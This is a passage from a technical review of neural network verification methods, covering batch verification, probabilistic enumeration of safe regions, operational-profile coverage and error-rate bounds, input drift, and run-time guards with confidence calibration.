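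The networks are larger than TwoSafe's, with up to 9,518 neurons, but each image domain contains only the images within at most 12/256 (about 0.05) of a single seed image, half the usual perturbation size for a local check on MNIST. The proof lets two inputs vary instead of one, but both stay close to the same seed image. The aircraft problems use larger regions, taken from the original benchmark, with ε = 0.1.

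VHAGaR, a verifier that Anan Kabaha and Dana Drachsler-Cohen published in 2024, computes the threshold τ, which is how far the winning label has to lead before no permitted perturbation can change it. The user therefore doesn't have to guess a value that may be too low to prove or too high for any input to reach. Like the other global properties, the one VHAGaR checks compares the network with itself, so it doesn't show whether a confident answer is correct.

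### Grouping to save work

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which Drachsler-Cohen also co-wrote, takes a more modest approach. Global verifiers can't yet handle networks as large as local verifiers can, so developers usually check the neighbourhoods of many test images and use the share that pass to estimate the whole network's robustness. The paper's verifier, BaVerLy, speeds up those checks by verifying similar neighbourhoods together.

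BaVerLy first runs the network on each image and records which ReLUs are active. It then clusters images of one class whose patterns are alike and proceeds in small batches:

1. It analyses each neighbourhood separately up to a chosen layer.
2. From that layer on, it analyses the whole batch as one problem.
3. If it finds no violation, every neighbourhood in the batch is robust.
4. If it finds a possible violation, it identifies the neighbourhood responsible, checks that one separately and continues with the rest.

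Checking neighbourhoods as a batch saves work because the solver doesn't repeat the later layers for each one. In the worst case, each ReLU doubles the number of cases. Suppose a network has six ReLUs before the chosen layer and six after it. Checking four neighbourhoods one at a time could take 4 × 2¹² = 16,384 cases. Checking them as a batch takes up to 4 × 2⁶ = 256 cases for the first part and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the second, where the solver must also track the four neighbourhoods. If one neighbourhood then needs its own check, that adds up to 4,096 cases. Real solvers rarely reach the worst case, so the actual savings are smaller.

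Larger batches share more work but make the estimates looser. BaVerLy learns the best size as it runs, by favouring sizes that have settled the most neighbourhoods per second. This made it 2.5 times as fast as choosing sizes at random.

BaVerLy's speed-up averaged 2.3 on sets of 100 images from one class. The smallest speed-up was 1.4, and the largest was for images of the digit 1 on a network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, where the total time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.75 hours. On the first 100 MNIST test images, which contain all ten digits and so have fewer similar neighbours, the speed-ups ranged from 1.4 to 2.6. The largest network had 7,144 ReLUs, but it classified only 48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its neighbourhoods had a radius of just 0.001.

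BaVerLy is complete, which matters when comparing two networks. In one test, 69 of 88 neighbourhoods were robust, but a faster incomplete method could prove only 56 of them robust. With an incomplete method, one network could look worse than another merely because the method's approximations suited it less well.

BaVerLy and DeepSafe both cluster inputs, but for different purposes. BaVerLy groups inputs to save computation, so a bad batch slows verification but doesn't change the result for any neighbourhood. In DeepSafe, the cluster defines what the verifier must prove, so a bad cluster can lead to a wrongly certified region.

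BaVerLy doesn't need to assume that every point in a cluster has the same label, but its results have the same limits as any other sample of local proofs, including the large variation between samples that Le and Cao found.

### Finding all the safe parts

A cluster check stops at the first counterexample, so it doesn't show whether the network fails in a tiny part of the region or in most of it. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) instead try to list every part of a domain where a network has a required property.

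An exact method checks the whole domain with a verifier and cuts it in half if it contains both safe and unsafe points. It repeats this on each half until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In one illustration, the domain is the unit square, and the safe parts are the right-hand half and a rectangle of 0.24 by 0.49 in the left-hand half, which together cover about 62% of the square.

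This soon becomes impractical, because every cut creates new verification problems that may each take exponential time. The overall task is also harder than ordinary verification, which only has to decide whether a violation exists. A complete list of safe parts would also show how much of the domain is safe. Marzari and colleagues show that their problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. No known method can do that counting efficiently. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast deterministic method can even approximate the count to within a constant factor.

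Their tool, ε-ProVe, settles for a probabilistic answer. It draws n random points from a region and runs the network on each. If every point satisfies the property, it lists the region as safe. If every point violates it, the region is unsafe. If the results are mixed, it cuts the region into smaller boxes, down to a minimum width ε. (This ε is a resolution and has nothing to do with perturbations.)

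The guarantee for one region follows from a short argument. Suppose less than a fraction R of the region is safe. Each random point is then safe with probability below R, and all n are safe with probability below Rⁿ. After n safe points, one can therefore say that at least a fraction R is safe, with confidence

α = 1 − Rⁿ.

At 99% confidence, this takes 459 points for R = 0.99 and about 4,600 for R = 0.999. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the network's size, and it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. However, too few points give only a weak guarantee. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the method with a region they declare completely safe after two samples, but at 95% confidence two samples show only that at least 22% of it is safe.

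A region that passes can still contain errors. The small network gives the wrong label on about 0.2% of the first star ball, and a sample of 459 random points would contain none of these errors about 40% of the time. ε-ProVe would then list the ball as safe. Its statistical claim would be true, since more than 99% of the ball is safe, but Reluplex would find a counterexample. The high safe percentage does not protect against an attacker who searches for the errors.

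Enumeration still needs someone to supply a domain and the output required there, so it doesn't replace clustering. A cluster's ball could serve as the domain and its label as the required output. After a failed or unfinished check, ε-ProVe could estimate how much of the cluster is safe and where the problems are. This would have been useful for the six aircraft clusters with counterexamples and the twelve or more that Reluplex left undecided. Irfan and colleagues used a sound verifier to do something similar for small drones, which takes longer but leaves no errors in the parts marked safe.

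### What each method covers

The table compares DeepSafe with four of the other tools. "True labels" means any outside information about the correct answer that the proof depends on.

| Method | What it quantifies over | Needs true labels? | What it leaves uncovered | Largest network reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSafe | Every input in a cluster's ball | Yes, one per cluster | Inputs outside the balls; wrong cluster labels | 300 ReLUs, for clusters proved safe |
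| TwoSafe | Every pair of nearby inputs in a box, with one or both confident | No | Uncertain inputs; confident errors that neighbouring inputs share | 500 ReLUs |
| SABRE | Every pair of nearby inputs in a box | No | Inputs outside the box; whether any score is right | 9,518 neurons |
| BaVerLy | Every input near each of a set of images | No, except to leave out misclassified images | The space between neighbourhoods | 7,144 ReLUs |
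| ε-ProVe | Random samples from each part of a domain | Yes, as the required output | Small unsafe parts that the samples miss | Only runs the network, so the number of ReLUs matters little |

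## How much do verified clusters say about reliability in use?

A developer deciding whether to rely on a network needs to know how often it will make mistakes in use. Proofs about clusters help only if the inputs the network receives fall inside the verified regions.

### Clusters, volume and coverage

For the small star-and-circle network, the verifier proved two of the three balls safe, the one around the circles and the one around the right-hand stars. These are two thirds of the clusters and, because the balls are the same size, two thirds of their total volume. Suppose 80% of the inputs in use fall in the left-hand ball, 5% fall in each of the others and 10% fall elsewhere. The verified balls then contain only 10% of the inputs. If the left-hand and right-hand shares were swapped, the verified balls would contain 85%, although the network and the proofs would be the same.

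Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. Coverage, written P, is the probability that an input drawn from this profile falls inside a verified region. The number of safe clusters and their volume do not determine it. Irfan and colleagues reported 97.68% for small drones, but this is a share of the volume of their boxes, and the share of real encounters could be higher or much lower.

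We can estimate P by recording inputs from the system in use and counting how many lie within the verified radius of at least one centroid, which requires no labels or further verification. If 300 out of 1,000 do, the estimate is 30%, and we can be 95% confident that P is above about 27.6%.

The inputs used for the estimate have to be new, because regions drawn around a set of points will usually contain a larger share of those points than of new ones. They also have to be roughly independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 1,000 images in about half a minute, but they may all show the same stretch of road. The ACAS Xu inputs probably form a grid, in which case they couldn't supply the estimate either.

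### From coverage to an error rate

The network's error rate in use has two parts:

error rate = P × (error rate inside) + (1 − P) × (error rate outside).

Inside a verified region, the network always gives the cluster's label, so it makes a mistake exactly when that label is wrong. Let q be the probability of a wrong label for an input in use that falls inside. Outside the regions nothing has been proved, and the error rate could be as high as 1. Therefore

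error rate ≤ 1 − P + qP.

With P = 0.30 and q = 0.01, the bound is 0.70 + 0.003 = 0.703. A guarantee that the network is wrong at most 70.3% of the time is of little use, even though every proof behind it is correct. The table gives the bound for other values.

| Coverage P | q = 0 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.7000 | 0.7003 | 0.7030 |
| 0.90 | 0.1000 | 0.1009 | 0.1090 |
| 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.0110 | 0.0199 |
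| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0110 |

A bound of 0.001 requires coverage of at least 0.999, even if every cluster's label is right throughout its region. It also requires q to be at most 0.001, even if the regions cover everything.

It takes about 3,000 labelled inputs from inside the regions, all with the right label, to be 95% confident that q is below 0.001. But if the network correctly classified 3,000 labelled inputs drawn from the operational profile, this would show with the same confidence that its error rate is below 0.001, without any clusters or verifier.

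Verification therefore saves labelling only where the clusters' labels can be trusted on other grounds, as with the small-drone system, whose lookup table defines the right answer. Suppose q is known to be zero and P is 0.9. To keep the overall error rate below 0.001, the error rate outside the regions has to be below 0.01. Showing this takes about 300 labelled inputs from outside the regions, instead of 3,000 from the whole input distribution.

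### Dividing the whole input space into cells

The weak point of the bound is the space outside the regions, where it assumes the worst. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by dividing the whole input space into small cells and estimating the network's error rate in each. They combine the estimates into a probability of misclassification per input, in four steps:

1. They make the cells narrower than the gap between differently labelled data points, so that each should have one true label.
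2. They estimate the probability that an input in use falls in each cell. To do this, they place a smooth bump on every data point, add up the bumps, and multiply the height at the cell's centre by the cell's volume.
3. They run the network on random points from each cell and count how many get the wrong label.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

For example, suppose three cells have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and error rates of 0, 0.01 and 0.2. The overall error rate is (0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.023. An unweighted average would give 0.07, because it counts the rarely visited third cell as much as the others.

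The estimates from steps 2 and 3 have some uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues combine their variances, treating all the estimates as independent, and add 1.96 standard deviations to the overall estimate to get an upper bound with 97.5% confidence. They admit that independence is hard to justify. They also assume that the data represent the operational profile and that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. Developers often break the first of these assumptions by collecting equal numbers of examples of each class, but step 2 could instead use unlabelled data from use or simulation.

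Cells that contain no data have no label to check against, so they need another assumption. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. They run it on random points in an empty cell and take its most common answer as the true label. If the network is wrong throughout the cell, its recorded error rate there is zero. DeepSafe, by contrast, takes its labels from outside the network.

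A verifier could replace the random sampling in step 3. If a verified region covers 80% of a cell, its label is right, and inputs are spread evenly across the cell, then the network's error rate in the cell is at most 20%. Zhao and colleagues suggest setting the error rate to the share of the cell that the robust region covers, which would be 80% here, but they presumably mean the share left uncovered.

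### Results for points and images

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points in the unit square and on two sets of images. The first set of points comes from a challenge by Siemens Mobility, which asked for an upper bound on the probability that a network misclassifies the next random point. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide.

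| Data | Error on test set | Unweighted average over cells | Weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens challenge, weighting raises the estimate because inputs are most common near the middle of the square, where the class boundary and most of the errors lie. The sparse points are spread more evenly, so weighting makes little difference for them.

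The gap between the first and last columns is harder to explain. If the data represent the operational profile, the error on a test set drawn from them estimates the same quantity as the weighted average. Yet the weighted average is lower by a factor of almost four for the Siemens points and almost ten for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that the networks are robust. The empty cells are another possible cause, since the network's errors there can go uncounted. This would fit the table, where the gap is widest for the sparse points and narrowest for the dense ones. The bumps in step 2 may also contribute. For the Siemens data they are 0.2 wide, a fifth of the square's side, which would move probability away from the crowded area near the boundary.

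The confidence bounds don't account for such errors. For the Siemens points, the printed upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, but the printed variance of 0.000004 would give a bound of about 0.88%. The printed bound would be right if 0.000004 were the standard deviation, so the column may be mislabeled.

Images produce too many cells to examine. Splitting the range of each MNIST pixel in two would create about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder, which compresses each image and then reconstructs it, and divided up the compressed space instead. This space has 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. For each cell, they generated images and tested the network on randomly changed versions of them. The estimates for images exceed the test error partly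 because they include these random changes.

One can conservatively count the network as always wrong in the cells left out. The bound then has the same form as the one for clusters, with P as the total probability of the cells examined. Zhao and colleagues suggest examining enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of the operational profile. The remaining 1% could still add 0.01 to the error rate, which is ten times the target in the earlier example.

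### Weighted samples and whole systems

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues replace the most probable cells with a random sample. They draw a ball around each data point, pick some of the balls at random, estimate the network's error rate in each, and average these rates, weighting each by the estimated density of inputs in its ball.

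This weighting appears to count the operational profile twice. If the data come from the profile, common inputs already appear more often among the balls, and the weights count them more heavily again. Suppose two areas of equal size contain 90 and 10 data points, and the network is right on every input in the first area but wrong on half of those in the second. The true error rate is 5%. The first area is nine times as dense, so the weighted average is (10 × 1 × 0.5) / (90 × 9 + 10 × 1), or about 0.6%. Equal weights would give the correct 5%. This may help to explain why the weighted estimates for MNIST were much lower than the unweighted ones.

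Experiments by Dong and colleagues also show why a more robust network can be less reliable. They compared ordinary networks with versions trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this training raised the test error from 8.54% to 16.28% but lowered the estimated rate of misclassification, because the network was more robust to small changes in the images. The training had the same benefit for a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises pipes, barrels and other objects. For a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs, however, it reduced a standard detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that a loss of this size can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the system less reliable.

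The error rate per input also has to be converted into a failure rate for the whole system. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes systems that respond to separate demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, from those that run continuously, such as flight control. The natural measure is the probability of failure per demand for the first kind and failures per hour for the second. A camera that takes 30 images a second, with an error rate of 0.001 per image, would produce 108 errors an hour. Whether any of them causes harm depends on the rest of the system, which might ignore a wrong label that lasts for one frame. Zhao describes how to convert error rates per input into system failure rates as an open research question and asks for complete case studies.

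*PRBench* (2025) aims to provide a standard benchmark for probabilistic robustness, which measures how often random changes to an input alter the answer. Zhao had noted that no such benchmark existed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies operational profiles to language models, using a distribution over the types of demand that users make. A model's reliability therefore depends on who uses it and for what. Grouping demands into types avoids dividing up a space of individual texts, though someone still has to choose the types.

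### When the inputs change

A proof about a region stays true wherever the network is used, but P and q depend on the operational profile. Suppose a developer measures P = 0.9 for a car's camera in summer, but P drops to 0.5 in winter because only half of the images fall inside the verified regions. Even with q = 0, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.5, although the network and the regions are unchanged.

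A limited change in the inputs can raise the bound only by a limited amount. If 5% of the inputs are of a new kind and the rest follow the old profile, the bound can rise by at most 0.05. An increase of that size would still be far too large for a target of 0.001.

A running system can monitor coverage without labels. A sustained fall in the share of inputs inside the regions is a warning that the old figures no longer apply. Dong and colleagues similarly suggest updating the operational profile from live data and using statistical tests to detect sudden changes.

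But monitoring P can't detect a rise in q. Inputs may stay inside a region but fall more often in a part of it where the cluster's label is wrong. The correct answer can also change while the inputs stay the same, for instance when a new rule changes what a traffic sign means. Detecting either change requires newly labelled inputs.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An operational profile describes inputs that arrive without regard to the network's weaknesses, so it does not describe the inputs of an attacker who looks for those weaknesses. If the verified regions cover 99.9% of ordinary inputs, an attacker who can submit any input will choose from the remaining 0.1% and may succeed every time. For this reason, Zhao associates worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with reliability.

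A proof protects against attacks that stay inside a region with the right label. But an attacker who can change an input by a distance ε may move it out of a region of radius r. The input is certain to stay inside only if it starts within r − ε of the centroid, so the relevant coverage is the share of inputs in these smaller balls.

In high dimensions, this share can be tiny. In the earlier example of random images with 784 pixels, the L1 distances from the centre average 196, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a ball of radius 196 contains about half the images. Changing every pixel by 0.01 moves an image by up to 7.84, and fewer than 3% of the images are close enough to the centre to be guaranteed to stay inside the ball. The share may be larger for clusters of real digits, but measuring P with the full radius would overstate the protection in the same way.

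### Retraining and random seeds

Checking the same regions after retraining can give very different results, even if the new network is just as accurate. In Le and Cao's experiment, the accuracy of the ten MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of certified images differed by 83 points between the highest and lowest networks. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

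Le and Cao's figures show that networks with similar accuracy can have different verification results, so P should be measured again for each network, even if the clusters are the same. The figures are for robustness around single images, so they don't show how much the coverage of verified clusters would vary between networks.

The variation also makes it hard to tell whether a change in training has helped. If more clusters are safe after retraining on counterexamples, the cause could be the new examples or just a different random seed. Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers that reported gains in certified robustness of 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, none with a confidence interval. All these gains were smaller than the largest standard deviation Le and Cao found on either dataset. A fair comparison would train several networks with and without the counterexamples.

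Another option is to train many networks and keep the one with the most verified regions. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test inputs, and that a network that does well on those inputs by luck may do worse on others. The objection is weaker for clusters, because a proof about a region is valid however the network was chosen. But it applies fully to coverage, so P has to be measured on inputs that weren't used to choose the network.

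The evidence about q is more durable because it concerns the regions and their labels. It remains valid for a retrained network if the regions and the operational profile stay the same, but it only helps in regions that the verifier proves safe for the new network.

### Safe regions as run-time guards

A system could also use verified clusters, like activation patterns, as a guard while it runs. It would measure each input's distance to the centroids and accept the network's answer if the input lies inside a verified region. The error rate among accepted answers is q, whatever the coverage. Measuring the distances to a few thousand centroids takes far less computation than a proof.

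When the guard detects that an input is inside a verified region, the system could return the cluster's label without running the network, because the verifier has proved that the network gives that label throughout the region. The network is needed only for inputs outside every region, which the proofs do not cover.

The system could reject all of those inputs and use a fallback. With P = 0.30 it would reject 70% of them, and the overall error rate would be

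0.30 × q + 0.70 × (error rate of the fallback).

Rejecting inputs is reasonable if a person can review them without hurry. An aircraft approaching another can't wait for a review, and the full lookup table that could serve as a fallback is too large for some small drones. In a partly automated car, a cautious fallback might assume that the driver will react slowly, and so sound an alert. If most inputs triggered alerts, drivers might learn to ignore them.

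The network can also be right about inputs outside the verified regions. Many ordinary inputs lie there because clusters are small, the label-guided algorithm left a point by itself, or the verifier ran out of time. A usable guard needs a way to decide which of the network's answers to accept for these inputs, and the network's confidence is the obvious candidate.

Raw confidence is often too high, including in networks that interpret drivers' behaviour, so the Safe-SCAD project on driver takeovers added confidence calibration for inputs outside the verified regions. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

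Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all the scores by a constant T before softmax. If star scores 4 and circle scores 0, the network's confidence in "star" is 98.2% without scaling and 88.1% with T = 2. Developers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out labelled data. Scaling never changes which label scores highest, so the cluster proofs still hold.

Overconfidence outside the verified regions can greatly raise a guard's error rate. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 inputs fall inside verified regions, where the error rate q is 0.01, which gives 30 errors. Of the other 7,000 inputs, the system accepts the network's answers on 5,000, with an average confidence of 98%, and sends 2,000 to the fallback. If the confidence is calibrated, about 100 of those 5,000 answers are wrong, and the error rate among all 8,000 accepted answers is 1.6%. If only 90% of the 5,000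 answers are right, 500 are wrong and the rate is 6.6%.

The labelled data used for calibration should come from outside the regions too. Suppose the network reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time over all inputs, 30% of which lie inside the regions. If it is right 99% of the time inside the regions, it is right only about 86% of the time outside them. Calibrating on all inputs would then overstate the network's accuracy outside the regions, where the guard relies on confidence.

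Calibration gives an average over past data, so it is a much weaker assurance than a proof and can fail when the inputs change. *Defensive Perception* (2023) warns that a shift in the data between training and deployment does not reliably lower a network's confidence. An unfamiliar input could therefore lie outside every region and still pass the confidence test. A maximum distance from the nearest centroid would catch some of these inputs, though it would also need testing on data from actual use.

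Predicting whether a system will stay safe may also be more useful than predicting a label with confidence. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) predicts the chance that a robot controlled from camera images will stay safe, and calibrates those predictions. A similar driver-alert system would predict whether the driver will take over in time, since a wrong label matters less if the driver still has several seconds to spare.
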